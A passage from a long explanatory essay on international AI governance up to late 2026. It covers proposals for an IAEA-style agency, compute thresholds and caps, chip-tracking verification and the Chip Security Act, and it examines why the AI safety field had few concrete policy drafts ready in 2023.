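Rivalry between the great powers made an international AI agency harder to create. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a United Nations University paper, pointed out that a few private companies, mostly American, had most of the safety expertise and computing power. The United States therefore had the most to lose from inspections. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

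Many specialists also expected, or preferred, several smaller bodies. The Carnegie Endowment predicted a "regime complex", a loose collection of institutions with overlapping jobs. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* warned the UN against creating a very broad AI agency without a specific mandate and suggested it would do better to work on technical standards and ethics. According to *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Maas, 2024), a single organisation has more authority and is easier for countries to take part in, but it may be slow and brittle, and the more members it has, the less they are likely to agree on. The UN's advisory body on AI decided in September 2024 not to recommend an agency yet, though it thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious.

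### What supporters say in reply

Some supporters argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) make this case in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. That organisation is a useful precedent because chemicals, like chips, have mostly civilian uses. The comparison is limited, though, because governments and companies badly want the most capable AI models, whereas chemical weapons have no legitimate use.

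The IAEA's slow start can also be an argument for founding an agency early, since an agency takes so long to mature. Maas gives the example of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. Its failure delayed effective control of nuclear weapons by decades. But he also notes that international lawyers can act too soon, as when they debated a treaty on the centre of the Earth in the 1950s.

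Robert Trager and colleagues addressed the problem of intrusive inspections by proposing an agency that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, the agency would check whether the national rules met an international standard, and members would put up trade barriers against countries that failed. Inspectors would see fewer secrets, and countries would have a commercial reason to join. This design probably has the best incentives of those proposed in 2023, but trade barriers work much better against small countries than against the United States or China. The agency would also need an international standard, which nobody had written.

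Others proposed a monopoly, in which one international laboratory would do all the most advanced work. The agency would then have less to monitor, because any large training run elsewhere would be a violation. But every government would have to give up its own frontier projects, and the United States had rejected much smaller concessions.

### What governments created instead

After Bletchley, governments held further summits and set up a network of national safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and its members were nine countries and the European Union, but not China. The institutes can compare methods and test models together, but they have no right to inspect anyone.

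In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every country. The panel does much of what Ho and colleagues wanted from their Commission on Frontier AI. A scientific panel was easier to create than an inspectorate because researchers already knew how to write reports and governments had to give up much less. The panel's creation therefore doesn't show that better inspection methods would have been enough to get an agency.

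China has founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it first proposed in July 2025. The organisation held its first summit in Beijing in 2026 and plans to have its headquarters in Shanghai, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran, a founding member, used the summit to call for affordable access to AI models and computing power for all countries. Providing such access is closer to the purpose of Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative than to that of an IAEA.

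### Draft treaties

One binding treaty on AI does exist. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets countries exempt their national security work, so it does little about severe risks from frontier models.

Outsiders have written more ambitious plans. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty requiring strict oversight of training above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the models and the developers' security and management, and the network of safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The plan builds on existing institutions, but they would need legal powers that no government has given them.

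In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, published a full draft agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs, banned some kinds of research, and tracked AI chips to check compliance. The institute conceded that the political will for this did not yet exist. The draft came more than two and a half years after GPT-4, but it gave diplomats specific articles to criticise, which Erdélyi and Goldsmith had not done.

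### The autumn of 2026

The idea became prominent again after that summer's incidents with AI agents. In September a candidate to succeed Guterres called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, as AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported. Almost two thirds of the leaders who spoke at the General Assembly mentioned AI, according to an internal UN report cited in the newsletter *Look to the Skies*. But they asked for different things. Türkiye wanted a UN convention, Singapore a framework convention, Britain a set of global principles, and Germany mandatory testing and incident reporting. More than 30 countries backed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that called for human control of AI and asked governments to explore whether a new institution was needed.

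In 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development. An international agency would have to use such tools, and even people who wanted international limits were still asking for them. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), a researcher at a Russian diplomatic academy said that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the spread of the technology was so hard to control.

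*Look to the Skies* recommends copying the International Civil Aviation Organization instead. Delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago in 1944 to agree on rules for air travel. The Americans wanted open competition, while the British wanted an authority to allocate routes and set fares. The delegates left this to deals between individual countries, but agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences because, as one American delegate joked, "everybody is against bad weather". The organisation now maintains 19 sets of technical standards, which national regulators enforce. Pilots and airlines can also report near misses without fear that the reports will be used against them in court.

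An AI agency like the one for aviation could leave chip exports to bilateral talks and concentrate on incident reports and common terms for testing. Governments could probably have begun this work in 2023, since it doesn't depend on secret-proof inspections. But airlines follow aviation standards partly because they want to land in other countries. A laboratory that trains a dangerous model for use at home doesn't need another country's permission, so this kind of agency would offer little protection against the case that worried OpenAI's founders.

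Later that autumn, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to agree by the following year on a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, and the Global Dialogue is due to meet in May 2027. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* predicts that the UN will coordinate, standards bodies will write the technical requirements, national governments will make the law, and independent evaluators will check compliance. By November 2026, governments had not settled who would have the power to enforce any of these rules.

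## What became of limits on training compute?

Some treaties that outsiders have drafted since 2023 would limit how much compute anyone may use to train a model. No government had adopted such a limit by December 2026. Several governments wrote training compute thresholds into their rules, but those rules don't stop anyone from training.

### Four different measures

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a government has chosen 10^26 as its threshold. The company's position depends on which measure the government has adopted:

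| Measure | What the government does | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Records where advanced chips are and who owns them | Train the model |
| Reporting threshold | Requires information about large training runs | Train the model, but tell the government |
| Licence | Decides on each application | Train the model only if the regulator agrees |
| Compute cap | Forbids every run above the threshold | Not train the model, however safe it seems |

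A licensing requirement becomes a cap in practice if the regulator refuses every application. Enforcing a cap requires something like chip tracking, since a government can't limit the use of computers it doesn't know about. But a government can track chips or collect reports without intending to stop anyone. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* likewise distinguishes monitoring compute from limiting access to it.

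### Who wanted a cap before 2023?

Hardly anyone had proposed a limit on training compute in print before 2023. The reading list *AI policy ideas* includes a 2021 paper by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark on why governments should monitor AI development, but none of its titles from before 2023 mentions a compute cap. This evidence is only suggestive, because a work can propose a cap without mentioning it in the title.

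The closest older idea was to regulate chip factories. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen examined whether governments could use such regulation to delay the emulation of human brains on computers. He thought they could, because fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. He credited a writer called Berglas with an informal version of the proposal, made between 2009 and 2012. Branwen considered only whether the plan would work and said he couldn't make the case for carrying it out. It would have made computers more expensive for everyone, including people with no interest in AI.

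Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace (2022) wrote that people worried about extinction from AI had historically "dismissed and ignored" strategies for actively slowing it down, though they were happy to discuss not speeding it up, or coordinating at some later date. She stressed that she saw only her own corner of a large community, and that others had recently begun to agree with her.

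Grace had collected many reasons for the neglect. People expected China or a less careful company to win the race, thought worldwide coordination was hopeless, or feared losing their friends at AI companies. Some imagined that slowing AI meant terrorism. She replied that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning and nuclear energy, usually without a world government. She listed possible actions, including reducing the compute available for AI through rules on production and trade, but didn't propose a ceiling on training runs.

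Grace answered the arms-race objection with a simple game. Two players each have ten units of wealth, and building costs one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, so both should build. She then added a 50 per cent chance that any building destroys everything. A player who builds alone now expects to lose 1 unit, compared with 0 if nobody builds. A player who holds back while the other builds loses all 10, compared with an expected loss of 6 if both build. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does.

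With Grace's other numbers unchanged, that advice holds when the chance of destruction is between 45 and 90 per cent. Below 45 per cent both players should race, and most AI researchers put the risk far lower than that. But Grace said the numbers were made up, and extinction is presumably much worse than losing ten units, which would sharply lower the 45 per cent threshold. If the real situation resembles this game, two governments might both respect a limit, provided each could check on the other.

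### Why compute?

Data and algorithms are easy to share and hard to take back, as *Compute governance literature review* points out, while chips are physical objects in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Compute is also a number. A company can estimate it before training and an inspector can check it afterwards, which are two of the advantages listed in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024). The usual estimate is

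training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs

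6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 FLOP

An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would take 116 days to do 10^26 operations. Training runs often reach less than half of full speed, so the actual time would be closer to nine months or a year. At around $30,000 a chip, the hardware would cost about $300 million. Few organisations can do this, and they all depend on a small number of chip factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen worldwide could make chips of the necessary quality.

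More training compute generally produces a more capable model, but compute is a less reliable guide to how dangerous the model is. In 2023, nobody could say how much compute would enable a model to help with a biological weapon.

### The proposals of 2023

The pause letter of March 2023 in effect proposed a temporary cap on AI training that would have ruled out systems "more powerful than GPT-4", as quoted in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. But developers learn how powerful a model is by training it, and OpenAI had not said how much compute GPT-4 took (outsiders later estimated about 2 × 10^25 FLOP). To enforce the pause, officials would first have had to choose a compute limit.

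Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*, he wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs and a ceiling on compute that would fall as training methods improved.

Others preferred a ceiling that would rise. One version from May 2023 would have started at 10^26 FLOP and doubled every year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used for frontier models was doubling about every six months. At that rate, starting from the estimate for GPT-4, the largest runs would have reached the ceiling in about 2025. Companies could have carried on as before for two years while governments built an inspectorate. By November 2023, Andrea Miotti had also helped write a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

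The most detailed work was on how to check compliance. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system that could support reporting rules, licences or bans. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, published it in the month of GPT-4's release. It has three parts:

1. **On the chip:** at random times, built-in software saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory. It also records a short digital fingerprint of them, called a hash, which the owner can't change without detection.
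2. **In the data centre:** the owner keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors check that this training really would have produced the weights that the chip recorded. They rerun only a few segments, on computers that both sides trust, so they never see the raw data.
3. **In the supply chain:** governments follow each chip from the factory and keep a directory of owners. Inspectors pick chips from the directory at random, check the serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.

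Random checks of chips work well against large training runs. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s secretly carries out a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP within 30 days. The run needs about 49,000 of the chips, so each random check has an almost even chance of finding one of them. Shavit calculated that about 60 checks a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching such a run. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, which used about 1/400 as much compute, would take more than 24,000 checks a year.

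He also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world for training runs of 10^25 FLOP. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

Shavit acknowledged that much of this system did not exist. The hardest missing part was a reliable way to detect a fake transcript. Researchers had developed a method for a similar problem, proving who had trained a model, but others had found ways to fool it. A government would also be harder to catch than an ordinary cheat, since it might spend more on the forgery than on the training run. There was no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or simulating the climate, so some chips would have to be exempt. Hundreds of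 thousands of chips were already in use, and many lacked the necessary security features.

Nobody had built the trusted computers or the directory either. Shavit called his work a high-level design and hoped critics would improve it. Governments could have started the directory immediately, but they could not have relied on the transcripts.

### What governments adopted

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its interim reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, more than any model then known had used in training. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, the capacity of about 100,000 H100s. The EU chose 10^25 for the AI Act, and American states later used 10^26.

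| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and test results |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents |
| California's 2025 law | 10^26 | Report serious safety incidents; large developers must also publish a safety plan |
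| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California's |

If compute doubles every six months, the largest training runs grow from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in only about 20 months.

How a law counts training compute can be just as important. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP if it includes only the parameters in use. Including all of them would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

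*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the American, European and British approaches all relied on companies' own figures. None included an independent technical way to check those figures or detect a training run that a company had not disclosed. Governments had adopted thresholds without the inspections that Shavit designed.

### A weaker cap, or a different idea?

These thresholds are closer to the older proposals for monitoring than to a cap, because they are meant to identify models that deserve attention. Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance?* describes compute as a proxy for deciding which systems should face extra evaluation. If the proxy picks out a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary tests and paperwork. Under a cap, the same mistake would prevent anybody from building the model. A government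 can therefore defend 10^26 as a reporting threshold with much weaker evidence than it would need for a cap.

The EU goes somewhat further, because the Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market, but a developer doesn't need permission to train a model using more than 10^25 operations.

A reporting rule could still make a cap easier to introduce later, since it gives officials a definition, a list of developers and some practice in measuring compute. Some people may have supported reporting for that reason. But before 2023 there was no well-developed proposal for a cap that governments could have weakened. Researchers had mostly proposed measuring compute, which governments then did.

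Supporters of caps continued to disagree about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only four specify a threshold, and the starting points for their outright bans range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At the recent rate of growth, the largest training runs would take about five years to grow by that factor of a thousand.

The lowest figure is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 used, and monitor those above 10^22. Sixteen H100s can do 10^22 operations in about a week. The institute would have preferred to limit capabilities rather than compute, a preference Sam Altman also expressed to the Senate in 2023.

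### Objections and replies

The usual objection to a cap on training compute is that training becomes more efficient. At the rate that Ho and colleagues cited, a tenfold gain every two years, a cap fixed at 10^26 in 2023 would by 2027 allow models that would have needed 10^28 when the cap was set. Governments could lower the cap each year. The institute's draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, a far more intrusive rule because it affects people who own no large computers. Even supporters accept that the need for enormous computing power won't last, as If Anyone Builds It's *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* concedes. So a cap can delay more capable models, but it becomes harder to maintain each year.

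Developers can also get around a cap through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one to get some of its abilities with much less compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, so a cap that applies to everyone also limits the models available to distil. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil. A cap doesn't stop developers from distilling the powerful models that already exist.

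Developers have also moved much of their effort to work done after the initial training. They use trial and error to improve a model's reasoning, then let it compute for longer before it answers. Lawmakers can count the further training toward a model's total training compute, as California does. The institute's draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. But a limit on training can't cover the compute a finished model uses to answer questions.

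Some proposals therefore limit the speed of a computing cluster as well. A cluster running at 10^19 operations a second, the speed of about 10,000 H100s, would take more than three years to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP. A speed limit would also restrict how much work copies of a finished model could do on that cluster, but it would affect companies that only want to run models for customers.

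*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes enforcing limits with chips that stop once they have used up a licensed quota. A company could get around this by splitting one large training run into many small ones. To prevent that, Shavit proposed requiring every run to start from random weights that inspectors can check, so that nobody could pass off a half-trained model as a new one. Software limits can also fail by accident, as when Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on one of its gaming chips and then released software that removed the limit.

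Renting chips from abroad is easier than any of these tricks. Egan and Heim (2023) warned in October 2023 that American export controls did not restrict the use of controlled chips through the cloud. The Commerce Department took a first step toward restricting such use in November 2026.

Another objection is that limiting compute could itself be dangerous. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues that whoever controlled the world's compute would have great power. One way to divide that power, mentioned in a University of Cambridge summary of a 2024 report on compute, is to require several parties to agree before anyone can start a risky training run, as with nuclear weapons. Shavit left personal computers out of his system partly because monitoring them would be unacceptable.

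The strength of this objection depends mostly on the threshold. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would affect a few very rich companies. The proposal in *If Anyone Builds It* would forbid individuals from owning more than about eight unmonitored H100s, which would affect small businesses and some researchers. As training becomes more efficient, a cap has to fall towards these lower thresholds to stay effective, so one that works for many years will probably need increasing surveillance.

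### Chip tracking and caps in late 2026

Chip tracking is now close to becoming American law, but its purpose is to stop smuggling to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

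The Commerce Department could check on exported chips through inspections, statements from companies or location signals. To locate a chip by signal, a trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software, which makes Foster's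 account easier to believe.

The first version of the bill, in 2025, gave the government six months, while the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allowed a year. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the act provides for "periodic" inspections, not random ones, so an owner might have time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but Shavit's method depends on random checks for the same reason. Officials would also learn only where a chip is under the act, and would still need something like Shavit's logs to learn what it had computed.

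Researchers have proposed new designs for caps on training compute, but no government has taken one up. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, some of them argue that anyone cheating would need hundreds of thousands of the older chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that those chips were doing something else. This plan relies less on proving what each chip has computed, since the new chips would be of little use for training. But governments would have to phase out the old chips, and the United States and China would both have to agree.

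In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose limiting the share of a company's compute used to make AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 64 to 19 per cent, and the company uses most of the difference to serve customers. Independent auditors would check the accounts. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving AI) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use it to prepare more durable measures.

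## Why had these things not been prepared?

Proposals for compute limits, an international agency and licences for frontier models all reached officials in 2023 with few details worked out. Some of the missing work was not especially hard, since the Center for AI Policy's small team later wrote a full licensing bill in about nine months.

In mid-2023, a long-time reader of an online forum popular with AI safety researchers asked why nobody had planned years earlier for when the outside world started listening. Some rejected the question because they thought the field had done well. Others offered reasons ranging from bad forecasts to a shortage of staff. Most of these are plausible, but each explains some gaps much better than others.

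### Nobody agreed on what to ask for

Luke Muehlhauser had described one cause in 2021, when he was running Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance. The foundation had worked on the subject since about 2015 and had struggled to find enough good projects to fund. He blamed three bottlenecks:

1. Few people shared the foundation's concern for the very long-term future, a view called longtermism, and fewer still had the right skills for AI governance. He guessed that a few thousand people worldwide would call themselves primarily longtermists.
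2. Nobody knew which intermediate goals to pursue. An intermediate goal is a nearer aim, such as a particular law, that should improve the eventual outcome of advanced AI.
3. It was hard to design research on that question that people outside longtermist circles could do.

The bottlenecks made each other worse. Open Philanthropy could have paid ordinary lawyers to work towards a clear goal, whatever they thought about the far future, but it needed the few longtermists to find one first. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced colleagues and reported very little consensus on which would do more good than harm. They disagreed even on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Somebody unsure about that will hesitate to draft a licensing law, since licences slow developers down.

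One reader replied that hardly anyone had tried the basic steps. They expected lists of possible goals, scenario planning and tabletop exercises, but had seen very little of any of these. Staff at several leading organisations, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and CSET, had told the reader that policy research wasn't happening or was somebody else's job. The reader also thought some goals were easy to identify, such as making sure key officials were well equipped to make decisions in a crisis.

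Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, but that it usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already sympathise with its conclusions. Even the goal of better-informed governments had critics, some of whom thought it harmless but unimportant. Outsiders can't check unpublished work, and a Senate aide couldn't use a private memo. His answer also doesn't address the whole complaint, since a tabletop exercise could have shown, without settling whether AI progress should be faster or slower, that senators would ask which agency should issue licences.

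The field was still collecting opinions on what its goals should be when officials began asking for advice. Open Philanthropy had commissioned a survey on the question, and Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* came out in March 2023, the same month as GPT-4. The team had sent it to 229 people it believed were knowledgeable, according to Rethink Priorities' *Publications* page. Readers had to request access to see even a summary of the results, although Rethink Priorities expected to approve every request.

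Another survey that year found much more agreement. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reported overwhelming support among 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for practices such as dangerous-capability evaluations, outside audits and red teaming. It is easier to endorse audits in general than to agree on what auditors should check. Still, disagreement about goals can't be the main reason good tests were missing, because nearly everyone wanted them. Such disagreement better explains the lack of a worked-out compute cap, which some in the field would have considered harmful.

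People could have started writing before the field agreed. Two groups could have drafted rival bills and let legislators choose. Agreement would have mattered more for deciding which bill to promote.

### Expecting a different timetable

Muehlhauser also guessed when the most important decisions about AI would be made. If that period began before 2100, he thought it would most likely start between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. Until the right goals became clearer, he advised people to build up skills and credibility, for instance by working in government. This was sensible advice for people who might have to wait four to forty years, but people who followed it would become experienced officials without having drafted any bills.

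His guess may still prove right. It was about the decisions that would most affect the outcome, and the 2023 hearings were not necessarily among them. But officials could want detailed help well before those decisions, and the field had little to give them because it had waited for clearer goals.

Other people had expected a sudden takeoff, in which an AI system rapidly improves itself from unremarkable to far beyond human ability. Participants in the 2023 discussion recalled that in the early 2000s the usual story had a brilliant programmer building such a system in a basement. Congress can't license a project it doesn't know about, so anyone who believed the story had good reason to focus on technical research. One participant thought most people worried about advanced AI had started out with this view, but was less sure that most had still held it in recent years.

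Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had instead thought for at least a couple of years that AI safety would become mainstream, but he assumed the field would gradually increase its demands as it convinced more people. The speed of the change surprised him, and he wrote that if he had foreseen it, he would have wanted the field to have more "huge asks" ready in advance. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, suggested in a talk later that year that people had combined the two errors, expecting a sudden takeoff in the technology and business as usual in politics.

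The reader who started the discussion wondered why GPT-3 had not been warning enough. It surprised many specialists when it came out in 2020, but that was during the pandemic, and most of the public never heard of it. ChatGPT followed about two and a half years later, which was enough time to write three bills that take nine months each. Bad forecasts explain why nobody was in a hurry, but not why people who had watched GPT-3 appear didn't prepare even a quick draft as a precaution.

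Forecasts also do little to explain the technical gaps. People who expected a sudden takeoff worked mostly on technical research, but auditors still had no usable interpretability methods in 2023.

### Research, drafting and the fear of doing harm

One participant, who had spent two and a half years building introductory websites about AI safety, thought the field had many thinkers and few doers. The thinkers had little faith in public debate and sometimes discouraged others from trying to reach a wide audience. In 2022, a contest for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk caused a row because some people found it too political. Someone who helped run it thought that attitude was fair for a research forum but had put people off advocacy that many now considered necessary.

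Another critic blamed the funders, saying they were reluctant to pay anyone they didn't know extremely well to build contacts with policymakers. According to this critic, one reason people gave for holding back was that the field lacked concrete policy suggestions. That reasoning is circular if proposals improve mainly through contact with officials, as Green-Lowe's did when his group talked to NIST.

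The criticism needs some qualification, because Open Philanthropy had funded CSET and the fellowships that placed people in congressional offices. But much of that work was meant to gain influence first and use it later. One commenter thought this had left almost nobody in Washington whose job was to work out policies against catastrophic AI risk, and called it one of the field's worst mistakes. Another replied that people already in government were well placed to lead once AI became a priority. Both could be right, because those people would still have needed policies to propose.

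The fear of doing harm had some basis. Several participants pointed out that action isn't always useful, and one cited OpenAI, whose founders had talked about safety from the start but whose work, in this participant's view, sped up AI development. A bad law can also be hard to repeal. Funders risk more with a clumsy campaign, which might turn one of the political parties against the whole subject, than with a useless paper, which wastes a grant.

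*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) describes much the same incentives three years later. Its author, who runs a think tank that does advocacy and admits to having a stake in the argument, says that research brings status while the work that changes policy is often invisible, and that funders consider research safer. In one example, about ten organisations wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a call for red lines on AI, but the submission named no specific risks because the drafters worried that officials who disagreed would stop reading. The author's group declined to sign the submission. This is one insider's account, but if it is accurate, the same caution persisted after 2023.

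These habits help explain the missing bills and the shortage of people on standards committees, where three years of work may earn a researcher little credit. They don't explain the state of interpretability research, which was prestigious and attracted very capable people.

### How many researchers for each advocate?

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. He went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted people mostly by job title, counting a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups, and made what he called a snap judgement about who worked on AI governance.

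He left out technical researchers, government employees, most professors, and organisations that mainly recruit people or raise funds. He also left out his own group of ten, which was about to close, and 22 people at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Three British organisations with 64 researchers between them did not count because they were not American. He didn't publish the list of names, although he offered to consider showing it to people with specific concerns, so most readers can test the result only by changing his assumptions:

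| Change to the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add his own group as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Add Epoch AI as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Add the three British organisations as researchers | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| Researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy, half as effectively | 182.25 | 65.9 | 2.8 |
| Researchers spend 25% of their time on advocacy, just as effectively | 151.9 | 106.4 | 1.4 |

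Green-Lowe made the 10 per cent adjustment himself and described the result as almost three to one. The 25 per cent figure is only an illustration, but a policy analyst in Washington might easily spend a quarter of the week briefing congressional staff. So researchers probably outnumbered advocates, but whether there were "at least three" for each advocate depends on how much advocacy the researchers did.

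The figure is also from 2025, so it is poor evidence about the field before GPT-4. For some of the gaps it counts the wrong thing, because somebody who drafts bills at a think tank would probably have the title of fellow or analyst and be counted as a researcher. Green-Lowe's ranking of activities is more useful. He put work inside government closest to the goal, followed by advocacy, drafting, commentary on particular policies, and general theory. He thought too much of the research was theory. A field with three researchers per advocate could have been well prepared if a third of those researchers had been writing bills.

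Green-Lowe compared the imbalance between researchers and advocates to a building site with five surveyors and one carpenter, since surveyors are only useful if there are enough carpenters to follow their plans. The comparison works for detailed studies that only an advocate would use, but less well for a draft bill, which a single advocate can show to a hundred offices. He accepted that the field had been right to concentrate on research a decade earlier, because a new field needs some theory.

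*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* takes its figure of 3.6 from Green-Lowe, so the figure is not a second measurement.

### Too few people

Several participants in the 2023 discussion thought the field had been too small. One asked what people could have done better with their time in 2018, when Shah was finishing a doctorate and starting a newsletter on alignment research, the journalist Kelsey Piper had begun writing about AI at Vox, and Jason Matheny would soon found CSET. Moving a computer scientist with no talent for publicity into media planning would have meant less research and might have achieved very little. Voters cared far more about the economy and health care than about AI, and there was no sign that this would soon change.

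A former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute said that in about 2019, colleagues there noticed growing hostility between researchers on AI ethics, who studied harms such as bias, and researchers on AI safety. They expected it to get worse once AI risk became mainstream, and had practical ideas for preventing this, such as paying people to attend each other's conferences. Nobody had time to carry them out. The institute had dozens of topics that each deserved a whole organisation, and a project on how to talk about such risks in public got about a fifth of one junior person's time.

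The prediction proved correct in late 2023, when congressional fellows with AI safety funding drew criticism. The researcher still thought the institute had made the right choices. One senior colleague, Toby Ord, had spent those years writing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk that some United Nations staff read.

As a rough estimate, drafting a law would have taken four people nine months, or three person-years. One participant objected that any plan would have gone out of date every couple of years, so suppose the team had written a new draft from scratch in 2018, 2020 and 2022. The total would have been nine person-years, less than 2 per cent of the 500 that a hundred governance specialists would have worked over those five years. The field was smaller in 2018, so the real share would have been higher, but still manageable. However, the same was true of every item on a long list,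 and nobody knew which one senators would ask for first.

A shortage of people explains the gaps in national security and China much better than it explains the lack of a draft bill. Expertise in either subject takes years to acquire, and no funder could have bought it quickly in 2022, whereas ordinary lawyers could have helped to write a bill. Nor was a lack of money the reason no bill was written, since Muehlhauser had said that Open Philanthropy couldn't spend money on AI governance as fast as it wanted. Someone who wanted to draft one might still have failed to meet the foundation's standards.

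### Who had asked for something concrete?

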